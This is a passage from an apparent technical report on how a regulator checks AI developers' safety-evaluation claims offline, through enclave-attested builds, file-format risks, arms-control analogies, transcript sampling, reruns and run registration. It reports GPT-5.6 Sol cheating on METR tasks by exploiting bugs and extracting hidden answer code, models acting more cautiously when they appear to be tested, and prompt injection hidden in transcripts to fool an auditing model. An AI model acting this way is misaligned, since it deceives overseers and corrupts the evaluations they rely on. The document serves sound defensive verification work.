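Some software is impractical to reproduce exactly, and some developers won't publish their source. In these cases, Hugenroth, who also worked on *Attestable Audits*, and his colleagues propose compiling the software inside a secure enclave. The hardware then signs a statement that a particular program was compiled from particular source files.

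1. A fresh enclave starts from a public software image, which the hardware measures.
2. A supervising program in the enclave opens a sandbox for the untrusted build.
3. The sandbox downloads the source code and build instructions and reports their digest to the supervisor. The supervisor accepts this digest only once, before any build instructions run.
4. The sandbox compiles the program and reports the digest of the finished file.
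5. The hardware signs the digests of the image, the source and the finished file together.
6. A transparency log records the signed statement, and the host shuts down the enclave.

The sandbox is necessary because the hardware measures only what the enclave starts with. Build instructions can run any command, so without the sandbox they could compile altered source and then replace the recorded digest with the digest of the unaltered version.

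The Cambridge and Linz researchers tested the system on eleven projects, including the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler and five Debian packages that nobody had managed to make reproducible. They didn't have to modify the source code of the large projects. The times below exclude the roughly 42 seconds needed to start the enclave.

| Build | Ordinary machine with a sandbox | Enclave | Enclave with a stricter sandbox |
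|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven projects | 1 h 22 min | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 14 min |
| Clang compiler | 54 min | 63 min | 79 min |
| NeoVim text editor | 185 s | 167 s | 312 s |

Overall, the enclave added 14% to the build time, and the stricter sandbox raised that to 62%. (The paper's introduction puts the increase at up to 68% for the stricter version.) NeoVim compiled faster in the enclave, which the researchers attribute to the enclave keeping all its files in memory. A regulator that builds a tool a few times a year could easily tolerate the extra build time of the stricter sandbox.

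The main attraction for an offline verifier is that one party can do the build and others can check it later without repeating it. Those checking need the chip maker's certificates and the finished file's attestation, but not the source. For example, an auditor could read a secret loader's source at the developer's office and sign its digest. The regulator could then check that the loader on the drive was built from the version the auditor had read.

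The method has the same weaknesses as enclaves, including doubtful protection when the developer owns the machine. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest running a reproducible build in enclaves from three chip makers, such as Intel, AMD and Arm. If all three files match, the result is sound as long as at least one enclave is secure. This is safer than testing a secret model on several makers' hardware, because a build of public code has no secrets to leak.

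### Files that run code when opened

A verifier with good tools can still lose control of the machine by opening a malicious file. The risk arises when the model loader interprets the file's bytes. Computing a digest doesn't carry this risk, because the program only reads the bytes.

Pickle files can run code because they store instructions for rebuilding an object. Some of these instructions make Python call a function with certain inputs. Normally the function builds a table of numbers, but it could delete files or edit the verifier's log. It runs while the file is loading, before anyone asks the model a question. It could also replace the grading function in memory, much as the radiation experiment replaced library functions. The test code would then count every answer as a refusal, even though its digest was right.

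A valid signature doesn't rule out malicious code here, since the signer may have planted it. Some loaders let a pickle file call only functions on an approved list. This is much safer than having no restriction, but it works only if the list and the loader have no gaps.

The safetensors format avoids the problem because its files contain no instructions. Each file starts with an eight-byte number giving the length of a text header. The header lists each table's name, number type, dimensions and position, and the rest of the file is plain numbers. Before using any of the data, a loader can check that each table's size matches its dimensions and number type. For example, a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each must take up exactly 33,554,432 bytes, so a file that lists a different size for it is faulty.

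| File | How it could run code | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in pickle format | Calls functions while loading | Safetensors |
| Python files that define the model's structure | The loader runs them as a program | Definitions already in the verifier's own loader |
| Chat template (rules for laying out a conversation as text for the model) | Can contain small programs of its own | A template that staff have read, in a restricted interpreter |
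| Transcripts in a spreadsheet | Macros | JSON or plain text |
| Documentation | Scripts inside a PDF | Plain text, or PDF/A, an archival version that forbids scripts |

A model folder can contain unsafe Python files even if its weights are in safetensors format. If the loader has an option to run those files, the verifier should turn it off.

When a developer sends only pickle files, staff can convert them on a spare machine and then wipe the machine. The original signature won't cover the converted files, so the verifier would have to record digests of both sets. The verifier would also have to compare the weights in the two sets, since malicious code could have changed them during the conversion. It is less trouble to ask the developer for signed safetensors files before the filing.

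### How nuclear inspectors handled the equipment problem

Arms-control negotiators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. The inspecting country wants a detector to report accurately on a weapon, and the host country wants it to reveal nothing else. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) observe in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that each side therefore wants to be the last to examine the equipment in private. A regulator and an AI developer would have the same disagreement over a computer that was about to hold the model's weights.

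#### Inspector-supplied equipment

Under the 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, inspectors could bring their own detectors. The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *Agreement Number 34* sets out the procedure:

- The inspecting side first handed over one of each item, apart from the calibration source, for the host to buy or examine. The host had 30 days to say whether it would permit the equipment.
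- When the sets for use arrived, the host had five days to examine them. It could partly dismantle them, with the inspectors present, but not damage them.
- The equipment then stayed in the host country, in tamper-proof containers that the inspectors supplied.
- For each inspection, the inspectors checked the containers, chose one set and had up to four hours to confirm that it worked.

The agreement lists everything in each set, even the spare batteries and measuring tapes. The electronics were neutron detectors, counters and pocket calculators, which are far simpler than a computer that can run an AI model.

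Its successor, New START, kept much of this approach. Vavrek and colleagues note that inspectors mostly confirmed that a detector responded to a radioactive source and did little or nothing to check the counter's software for tampering.

#### Joint design

Inspectors often get only a brief and restricted look at host-supplied equipment. Norway and the United Kingdom jointly designed an "information barrier" that measures the ratio of two plutonium isotopes and displays only whether it is above an agreed threshold (*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, 2015). According to Hoibraten (2011), each country built a prototype from the agreed design.

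The teams wrote two versions of the software to learn which would be easier to check. One was in Ada, a language that needs a compiler, and the other was in assembly code, which is much closer to the machine's own instructions. They also tested the device on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, but stressed that it was a research tool and would be difficult to use in the field.

An earlier exercise by the two countries went less smoothly. In December 2010, Norwegian inspectors visited a British nuclear site standing in for a fictional country's weapons laboratory. The hosts withheld the building plans and the design of the weapon containers. As a result, the inspectors couldn't rule out that the hosts would fool their detector, and they never settled on an inspection strategy. A regulator inspecting an AI system therefore needs to know about the room, the wiring and the neighbouring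 machines as well as the test computer.

In June 2022 the two countries, joined by Sweden and the United States, tried inspector-supplied equipment at Y-12, an American nuclear weapons facility. The *2022 Data Authentication Demonstration* examined how the host's security checks affected the inspectors' trust in the resulting data.

#### Random selection

MacArthur and colleagues propose a way to satisfy both sides. The host and inspector design a machine together, then the host examines several identical copies and approves them all. The inspector picks one at random for the inspection and takes at least one other home to dismantle. Since the host doesn't know which machine the inspector will use, it can't tamper with only that one.

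Suppose a developer has approved ten computers for a test, and the regulator will use one and dismantle another. If the developer doctors five, the chance that the regulator uses a doctored machine and dismantles an unaltered one is 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28%. If the regulator dismantles three, the developer does best by doctoring only two, and its chance of success falls to about 13%. These figures assume that the regulator always finds the tampering when it dismantles a doctored machine.

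The selection has to happen before the test. Tolk notes that nobody can use this procedure on a device that has already measured a sensitive item, because the host won't let the device leave. A developer would likewise want to keep or destroy any disk that had held its weights.

### Where the comparison fails

Random selection works for hardware but not for software, because all copies of a program have the same digest and share any hidden switch. However, a regulator can build its own copy of a program and compare the two bit by bit, which nobody can do with a radiation detector.

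Arms-control equipment is also designed to be simple. Vavrek and colleagues think that an ordinary computer with a full operating system and many outside libraries is unlikely to be acceptable around nuclear warheads. Testing a large model requires that kind of computer plus several GPUs. Even a complete teardown might not show that the computer can be trusted, because current methods can't fully inspect the tiny circuits in modern digital chips, according to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026). That work avoids the problem by using analogue electronics, but nobody can run a language model that way.

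The relationship between the parties is different too. MacArthur and colleagues rely partly on reciprocity, since a country that abuses its position as host will soon be the one inspecting and could be treated the same way. An AI developer never inspects its regulator, so the regulator would need another source of leverage, such as refusing to accept results from equipment it couldn't examine.

One idea borrowed from arms control does suit software well, which is to use a simple device for a small task. Arms-control researchers have been developing a box that reads a memory card and displays a root digest on a screen. Its parts cost around $100, and after using it, either side can give it to the other to take apart. Such a device might read 5 MB a second. At that speed, it would take about 44 hours to read 800 GB of weights, but it could check a 20-kilobyte manifest almost instantly.

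### An auditor in a box

A more ambitious device would examine secret records and report only a conclusion. In a 2026 proposal called "auditor in a box", a publicly available language model runs inside a secure enclave. The two sides write and sign a plan that specifies the inputs, every instruction to the model, and the permitted outputs. They send the enclave their encrypted data. If the plan limits the output to a single yes or no, even a badly behaved model could leak only one bit per run. A public demonstration runs example plans from start to finish, but it isn't ready for regular use.

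In the invented case, the plan might tell the model to read all 12,000 transcripts and check whether at least 98% are refusals. The answer would be yes if the instructions count the 600 empty replies as refusals and no otherwise, but the hardware attestation would be valid either way.

The model in the box has to be trustworthy as well. A developer could hide a sentence in a transcript telling the model to count everything as a refusal, which is called prompt injection. Because the model is public, the developer could practise on its own copy until this worked. A secret model would prevent such practice, but the developer would then have to trust a model that it couldn't examine. A false accusation from that model might serve as a signal, for example to reveal to the regulator that the developer was using a certain training technique. An alternative is to use five secret models from auditors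 in different countries and release an answer only if at least three of the models gave it.

Under the proposal, a developer that the box wrongly flags can appeal by submitting further evidence, which the box examines under instructions that both sides have signed. A public record lists every failed appeal, so that a developer can't quietly keep trying until one succeeds.

The single-bit output that protects the developer also makes the box hard to test. Vavrek and colleagues expect their random-input method to be less useful for information barriers, which typically release between one and six bits. Before trusting the box with real records, both sides should therefore test it on many invented records with known answers, including some that contain hidden instructions.

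The regulator in the hypothetical case already has the transcripts and can have people read them, so it has little need for a box. A box is more useful for records that a developer won't hand over, such as training logs. There too, it can examine only what the developer puts into it, unless an inspector has traced the records to the machines that produced them.

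## Testing whether an evaluation record is true and complete

An evidence package can pass every check described so far and still contain a false claim. A signature shows who made the claim, not whether it is correct. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates a developer's self-reported evaluation results as giving very little confidence on their own.

The record behind a claim can mislead in four ways:

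- Someone invented transcripts or altered real ones, for example by changing a harmful answer into a refusal.
- The transcripts are genuine, but the developer left out other runs that went badly.
- The record is complete, but the grading is misleading, as with the 600 empty replies that counted as refusals in the invented case.
- The whole test was sound, but customers use a different model.

A verifier has four offline tests, listed here from cheapest to most expensive.

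| Test | What it can expose | If the developer withholds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Check the record against itself | Wrong totals, missing files, careless forgeries | Still possible |
| Regrade a random sample of transcripts | Wrong or lenient grades | Still possible |
| Rerun a sample of the prompts | Invented answers, a substituted model | Only on the developer's machine or in a secure enclave |
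| Run the verifier's own prompts | A model trained on the test questions | Only on the developer's machine or in a secure enclave |

None of them reliably exposes a run that the developer left out, which takes preparation before the test begins.

### Checking the record against itself

A short program can confirm that the record holds 12,000 transcripts with 12,000 different request numbers, that the grades add up to 11,760 refusals, and that every transcript names the same model and settings. It can also check whether the recorded times are possible. At 300 tokens each, the answers come to 3.6 million tokens. A machine that generates 1,000 tokens a second would need an hour for that, so if the log shows the test finishing in ten minutes, something in the log is wrong.

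Missing material is harder to notice than wrong material, so staff should list the files they expect before they open the record. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a good starting list. It includes the exact versions of the model, tokenizer and chat template, the raw prompts and outputs, the scorer's version, a score for each item, and the logs. (The same work notes that these files don't accompany its own experiments.)

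An evaluation record can have gaps even when nobody is dishonest. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system for recording what AI agents do. In its evaluation, three entire streams of evidence went unrecorded while the recording appeared to succeed. The researchers noticed only because they compared the output with a declared list of what it should contain. In another test, a server accepted 41,774 uploads without reporting an error but wrote none of the accompanying metadata.

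These checks catch accidental errors and crude forgeries. A careful forger will pass them, because a program can generate consistent false transcripts as easily as another program can check them.

### Regrading a random sample

Reading all 12,000 transcripts would take one person months, but a few hundred are enough to expose a widespread fault. If 1% of the entries are false, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one of them.

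**chance of finding at least one false entry = 1 − 0.99^300 = about 95%**

For the same 95% chance, the verifier needs a sample of roughly 3 divided by the share of false entries. If 0.1% of entries are false, the verifier has to read about 3,000. That may not be worth the effort, since 12 false entries out of 12,000 change the refusal rate by only a tenth of a percentage point.

As with sampled zero-knowledge proofs, the verifier has to choose the sample after the developer has committed to the record, in this case by signing it. Two people should grade each sampled transcript separately, without seeing the developer's grade, and a third should settle their disagreements. The disagreement rate is also worth reporting, because if careful readers disagree about 5% of the answers, a dispute over whether the model refuses 98% or 95% is partly about what counts as a refusal.

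In the hypothetical case, 5% of the transcripts are empty replies, so a sample of 300 should contain about 15. The readers would probably spot the fault in the grader within the first hour.

The 95% figure holds only if readers recognise a false entry when they see one. They will recognise an empty reply marked as a refusal, but without access to the model they can't recognise a well-written refusal that it never produced.

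### How grading rules change a result

Honest graders can reach very different results from the same transcripts. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced models, showed this in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes in half of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

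METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. A developer could have published only one of them and made a literally true statement. Whichever figure the developer chose, a digest of the transcripts would still have matched.

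The empty replies in the invented case can be counted in the same three ways. Counting them as refusals gives the claimed 98%, and counting them as failures gives 93%. Discarding them leaves 11,160 refusals out of 11,400 requests, or 97.9%, just below the claim. Counting them as refusals is defensible if the claim is about harm, since an empty reply harms no one, but it is a poor choice if the claim is about refusals, because the technical fault that produced the empty replies may not occur in the product customers use.

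Grading programs also differ in how they recognise a refusal. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) used an AI model to score 60,112 answers from six leading models. Classifying refusals by keywords instead would have changed four of his five exploratory findings and reversed some of them. Most safety scores shifted by 5 to 20 percentage points depending on whether the same questions included multiple-choice options, although the two formats also needed different scoring methods.

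A verifier should therefore look for a written grading rule dated before the test. If there isn't one, the verifier can regrade the sample under each reasonable rule and report the range of results.

### Rerunning a sample on the supplied weights

A verifier with the weights can run the model with the system prompt, safeguards and settings from the signed statement, give it some of the evaluation's prompts, and count how often it refuses.

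Suppose the verifier reruns 400 prompts chosen at random. If the model really refuses 98% of them, about 8 failures are likely, but chance could easily make it 5 or 11. The verifier needs a threshold, fixed before the run, that an honest developer will seldom cross. Fourteen failures works well:

| True refusal rate | Expected failures in 400 | Chance of 14 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 8 | 3% |
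| 97% | 12 | 32% |
| 95% | 20 | 94% |
| 93% | 28 | 99.9% |

An honest developer whose model refuses exactly 98% of prompts would trigger a false alarm about 3% of the time, while a model that refuses only 95% would fail the test more than 90% of the time. The verifier could reduce false alarms by running a second set of 400 prompts after any failure. The honest developer would fail both sets only about 0.1% of the time, and the 95% model would still fail both 88% of the time.

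A pass is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a model that refuses only 97% of the prompts still passes about two times in three. To catch that model 95% of the time at the same false-alarm rate, the verifier would need about 3,000 prompts and a threshold of 75 failures. Whether detecting a difference of one percentage point justifies more than seven times as much testing depends on how the regulator will use the result.

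Generating 400 answers of 300 tokens each would take 40 minutes at 50 tokens a second. The main expense is a machine that can hold an 800 GB model, and a regulator may not be able to afford a rerun for every filing. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that an independent evaluator rerun 2% of submissions, including at least one from each organisation per cycle. That could work for a large public benchmark. A regulator that received a dozen filings a year and applied only the 2% rate would rerun about one every four years, so it should choose which filings to rerun by their importance instead.

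### Why honest reruns differ

If the verifier reruns a prompt and gets different words, that doesn't prove someone has altered the transcript. The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, even with settings that always select the most likely next token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran one prompt 1,000 times with such settings and got 80 different outputs.

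The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change their sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A language model does billions of such additions. When two possible next tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may be different.

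The order changes mainly because servers process many users' requests together. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a prompt may share a batch with a different number of other requests each time, and batch size affects how the processor divides up its sums. A verifier's sealed machine has no other users, so it can keep the batches the same across reruns, but it can't easily recreate the batches from the developer's original run.

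Engineers can remove this source of variation by making the processor divide its sums in the same way whatever the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab's version gave identical output in 1,000 runs of a small model, with an overhead of about 61.5%, and that the team behind SGLang, a program for running models, later reduced the overhead to about 34%. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a developer building the same property into its software from training onwards. The slowdown deters companies that serve customers, but a regulator rerunning 400 prompts can tolerate it. In one measurement in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed reproducible output reduced a server's speed by 56% for everyone in the batch.

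Turning on a "deterministic" setting doesn't guarantee an exact match. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested such settings in two widely used programs, vLLM and SGLang. They compared the raw scores a model gives every possible next token while varying how the program batched requests, divided long prompts and reused earlier work. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations matched every time. With Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every category, and vLLM's setting failed all 90 comparisons in which it divided the prompt differently. The researchers' own program, whose design they checked with mathematical proofs, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Their definition of determinism covers one fixed model and configuration, so meeting it wouldn't ensure that a regulator's machine produces the same scores as a developer's different hardware.

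*Inference for Reasoning Models* sensibly requires exact equality only when someone replays the same bytes along the same deterministic path, and accepts statistical agreement for most other findings. A word-for-word match is strong evidence that the transcript is genuine, but a mismatch means very little until the verifier has measured its size.

### Telling rounding from a different model

Karvonen and colleagues measure mismatches token by token. Models usually pick the next token partly at random, using a starting number called a seed. Anyone with the seed can recreate the same random choices, so the evaluation record should include it. The verifier then checks a transcript as follows:

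1. Feed the prompt and the recorded answer to the supplied weights together. This is often three to five times faster than generating the answer again.
2. At each position, compute the model's score for every possible token and add the random amounts that the seed produces.
3. Find the token with the highest total, and subtract the total of the token in the transcript.
4. Average these gaps over many tokens and compare the result with the average from honest runs.

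Suppose the totals at the start of an answer are 5.3 for "I", 4.9 for "Sure" and 2.1 for "The". The gap is zero if the transcript begins with "I" and 0.4 if it begins with "Sure". Rounding that changes each total by about 0.01 could swap two nearly tied tokens, but it couldn't produce a gap of 0.4.

In the experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly when both sides used the right model. The method detected a copy stored in 4 bits per weight after 300 tokens, with a score above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect because a slightly altered model often produces the same words. *IMMACULATE* (2026) relies on a similar observation that rounding errors follow a stable pattern when the right model is used, and that substituted or heavily compressed models clearly deviate from it.

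In the largest model tested, which has 30 billion weights, the differences between two kinds of GPU were enough to hide a small change in the randomness setting. One alternative program for running that model differed from the reference about as much as a mild form of compression did. The verifier therefore needs either the developer's exact configuration or a set of honest runs on several machines to show how much variation is normal. The invented model has about 400 billion weights if it uses 16 bits for each, so thresholds from smaller models may not carry over to it.

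Karvonen and colleagues tested faulty settings and compressed models, but not forged answers. A forged refusal should still produce a large gap at the point where the real model would have begun to comply. But the seeds have to be fixed in advance, perhaps by a public random beacon. Otherwise, whenever the model failed to refuse a request, the developer could try new seeds until it did and record only the last attempt, and that transcript would match perfectly.

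### Running prompts the developer hasn't seen

A model trained on the 12,000 test requests will refuse them again when the verifier reruns them. New prompts can show whether it has learned to refuse hazardous requests in general or only the ones in the test.

The comparison works only if the new prompts are as difficult as the old ones. Suppose the model refuses 98% of the developer's prompts and 90% of the verifier's. The model may have seen the developer's prompts in training, or the verifier's prompts may be harder. Running both sets on an unrelated public model would help to tell which. If that model refuses both sets equally often, they are probably similar in difficulty, and the developer should explain the gap. The verifier's prompts should stay on the verifier's machine afterwards.

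Ordinary prompts can't settle a claim about very rare harm, because testing it would take an impractical number of them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a harmful model would fail 1% of the time, 299 clean answers keep the chance of wrongly clearing it below 5%. If it would fail once in 100,000 times, staying below 5% takes about 300,000 clean answers.

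Skilled testers can get stronger evidence from fewer attempts. In Kaur's illustration, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, which would otherwise take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a failure rate of one in 1,000. An attack that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models provides no evidence, however high its success rate. For rare harms, a verifier should spend its time on a few attacks that separate safe models from unsafe ones. Choosing them is hard because nobody has measured how often most attacks succeed against each kind of model.

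A model may also behave differently when it is being tested, and no check of the record can rule this out. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports research in which models answered more cautiously when the person asking appeared to be an AI company's employee.

### When the developer withholds the weights

Without the weights, a verifier can still check the record's consistency and regrade its transcripts on its own machine. These checks can reveal grading errors, but they can't establish that the model produced the answers.

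Inspectors can rerun prompts at the developer's site, where they can recompute the weights' digests and watch the run. Because they depend on the developer's computer, they should choose the 400 prompts on the day of the visit and bring some of their own. Running the test in an enclave reduces that dependence, but by less when the developer owns the machine.

In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a spot check for models too large to fit in an enclave. A language model processes text through a series of layers. While the developer runs the model normally, its software saves the numbers that pass between groups of layers and gives the client digests of those numbers. Later the client picks some groups at random. An enclave on the developer's side loads only those groups, recomputes their output, and checks that it matches the saved numbers within a tolerance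 for rounding. The client never sees the weights. If the developer faked 1% of the groups, checking 300 would catch at least one fake about 95% of the time, as with transcripts.

The design requires the developer to save this material during the test. If the developer doesn't, a regulator can't ask for it afterwards. The researchers also exclude attacks on the enclave from their scope.

### Finding runs that the developer left out

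The checks described so far examine only what is in the record. A developer that ran an evaluation many times could pass all of them by submitting one honest, well-graded run and leaving out the rest.

Chatbot Arena is a public site where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test several models privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private variants in the run-up to Llama 4's release.

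The researchers didn't see the private variants' scores, so they couldn't measure how much Meta gained. However, they submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were around 20 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance, but a company that may discard the lower score still benefits from it. The study's simulations are less helpful because one passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while another gives about 50 points from testing 20. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with Meta and has its own models on the site.

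The effect on a safety claim could be large. As in the random-beacon example, a model with a true refusal rate of 97.8% has about a 5% chance of reaching 98% in a single test. If a developer tests 27 such variants on different selections of requests, the chance that at least one reaches 98% is 1 − 0.95^27, or about 75%.

Medical researchers, who face the same temptation, register trials before starting them. Gringras calls this practice "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, but several groups are trying to change that. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a protocol for registering and reporting AI evaluations. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to state what result would have changed their conclusion. It gives full credit only if they also disclose whether they registered this in advance,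 publicly or with a credible third party. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) tells reviewers to ask how many configurations the researchers tried.

For a regulator, registration could work like this:

1. Before testing, the developer files a signed plan with the model's digest, the rule for choosing requests, the grading rule, the pass mark and the number of runs.
2. Each run gets the next number in a single sequence that covers every variant of the model.
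3. Before sending the first prompt, the test program enters a start record in a transparency log and saves the receipt.
4. Every start record gets a matching end record, with either a result or the reason for stopping.
5. The verifier imports the log and accounts for every number.

If the log has start records 1 to 27 and the package contains only run 19, the developer has to produce the other 26. Singh and colleagues recommend a similar rule for Chatbot Arena, a ban on retracting scores after submission.

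Plans sometimes need to change. Gringras registered questions to measure sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and later realised that they didn't. He disclosed this, registered replacement questions in an addendum, and kept the originals for comparison. A verifier should accept a dated amendment like this, but be much more suspicious of one made after the results came in.

A developer can get around registration by secretly running the test on another machine until a version passes, and only then filing the plan. Numbered runs don't prevent this, because the secret runs never get a number. Choosing the requests after the filing helps, since a rehearsal on other requests can't guarantee the result. It helps more if the evaluator withholds the requests until the run starts. An auditor can also compare the log with the developer's records of computer use and talk to the staff who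 ran the tests. Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, as saying that auditors need access to people above all.

An outside evaluator's results can go missing too. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it did not change its conclusions because of the review, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any risk conclusions that relied on confidential information. Reports seldom give the background needed to judge whether a developer influenced what the evaluator reported. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on several kinds of disclosure. The reports averaged 0.35 for disclosing what access evaluators had and 0.15 for disclosing how the developer chose and paid them. A verifier should ask each evaluator directly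 whether it has sent everything it found.

### Comparing the tested model with the deployed one

Matching digests show that the claim refers to the weights on the drive, but customers may be using different weights. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found no documented way for an outsider to confirm that the model answering a request is the one in the published evaluation. Only Anthropic even partly met the test of naming the exact version it had evaluated. The model name returned with an answer is not independent confirmation, because the provider supplies it.

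Model substitution happens, at least among companies that serve other developers' models. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the original weights. Cost is a likely reason, because smaller and more compressed models are cheaper to run.

An offline verifier that holds the weights can make the comparison with some help from a connected office:

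1. The office sends a few hundred harmless prompts to the public service from an ordinary customer account, with the randomness turned off.
2. Staff carry the prompts and answers to the offline machine on a fresh disc.
3. The machine measures how closely the supplied weights predict each answer, as it would for a transcript.

Karvonen and colleagues used this approach on outside companies serving Llama 3.1 8B. It is harder with a developer's own product, which may add a hidden system prompt or prevent customers from turning off the randomness. Either could cause a mismatch, so the verifier should ask for the product's settings before concluding that the weights are different. If the service doesn't allow fixed settings, *One Token Is Enough* describes a cruder substitute, in which the verifier repeats trivial questions with one-token answers many times and compares how often each answer appears.

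A regulator without access to the weights can collect the model's answers during the official test and every month afterwards. A sudden change in the pattern of answers would show that something about the service had changed, though not whether it was the model, the system prompt or a filter. The regulator would then have grounds to ask the developer which had changed and whether anyone had repeated the safety test since.

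## Reaching a verdict and reporting its limits

The regulator in the invented case now has a valid signature, 160 matching digests and 600 wrongly graded transcripts. Separate findings on the claim's origin, integrity, subject, currency and truth would be more useful than a single verdict, because a "pass" would hide the grading fault and a "fail" might suggest forgery.

Each finding gets one of three marks:

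- **Verified:** the verifier did every check planned for that question, and all of them passed.
- **Failed:** at least one check, made with adequate evidence, contradicted the claim.
- **Not verifiable here:** evidence or equipment was missing.

The findings depend on one another. If the transcripts don't match the signed digest, regrading them provides no evidence about the record the developer signed, so the attestation's truth is not verifiable even if the grades are good.

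A developer that expects a bad result has a reason to abuse the third mark by withholding the material that would reveal it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, in line with existing standards for financial audits. The report should therefore give a reason beside every "not verifiable here" and name whoever could supply the missing item. If the laboratory's own computer is too small to run the model, the laboratory shouldn't hold that against the developer.

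### Deciding the invented case

It is October 5, and this morning staff imported a revocation list issued on October 4. But the laboratory imports snapshots of the transparency log only once a month, and its newest one is from September 14. The regulator doesn't yet publish a bulletin.

| Finding | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The certificates lead to the regulator's own root. The revocation list dates the theft of the key to September 10, but the signature has a trusted timestamp from August 21 | Verified |
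| Integrity | The weights, transcripts, test code and documentation match the signed digests, and the drive holds no unlisted files | Verified |
| Subject | The root digest in the signed statement matches the weights on the drive | Verified, for the drive only |
| Currency | The results are at most 48 days old, and the limit is 90. The log shows no withdrawal up to September 14, but the laboratory has nothing later to search | Not verifiable here |
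| Truth | Of 300 sampled transcripts, 15 were empty replies graded as refusals. A program then found 600 in the whole record, which leaves 11,160 refusals, or 93% | Failed |

Truth is marked "failed" because the signed documentation defines a refusal as an answer that declines the request, so an empty reply doesn't count.

The regulator decides not to rely on the claim. It sends the developer the numbers of the 600 transcripts and asks for a corrected, signed claim within 14 days. In its letter, the regulator says it found a grading fault and no sign of forgery. It doesn't adopt 93% as the official figure, because nobody has signed that figure and the laboratory hasn't established whether the developer left out other runs.

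If the grading had been sound, the missing log data would have led the regulator to hold the claim until the next snapshot on October 12. One failed finding is enough to stop anyone relying on a claim, but an unverifiable finding matters only if the decision depends on it. A historian studying the transcripts, for example, might not need to know whether the developer later withdrew the claim. Adding the findings up into a score would be a mistake, because "three out of five" could describe a sound claim with two gaps or a forgery with intact files.

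### What the report has to record

A second laboratory should be able to repeat the check and get the same marks. For that it needs:

- **Trust roots:** the full digest of each root, its source and the date of import.
- **Revocation and log data:** the number and issue date of each revocation list, and the date and root digest of the log snapshot.
- **Clock:** how staff checked the time and how far out it could be. Here they used a trusted timestamp, which fixed the time to within 40 minutes.
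- **Tools:** the version and digest of every program and container image, with the options staff used.
- **Samples:** the number of transcripts, the random number that selected them, the grading rule and how often the two readers disagreed.
- **Withheld material:** what the verifier asked for and didn't get, the reason, and which finding it affects.
- **Expiry:** the date on which the verdict lapses, and the events that end it sooner.

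The verdict should lapse as soon as any of its dated evidence becomes too old. The claim expires on November 19, but the regulator uses a revocation list for at most eight days, so a list from October 4 is good only until October 12. Staff can renew the verdict that day by importing a new list and repeating the checks that involve dates, without reading the 800 GB of weights again.

Some events should end a verdict at once, such as further training of the model or a change to its system prompt. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when an assumption behind them no longer holds, because a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They acknowledge that the field hasn't agreed on how large a change should trigger a new assessment, so for now each report has to set its own threshold.

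The verifier should sign the finished report and get a trusted timestamp on it. The same goes for any redacted version.

### Checks to repeat once a connection is available

The machine should stay sealed. Staff in the regulator's connected office can work from a list of serial numbers and digests, which exposes neither the weights nor the test prompts. If the machine is on a classified network, even that list may need approval before anyone can take it off the network.

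| Late check | Result that causes trouble | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|
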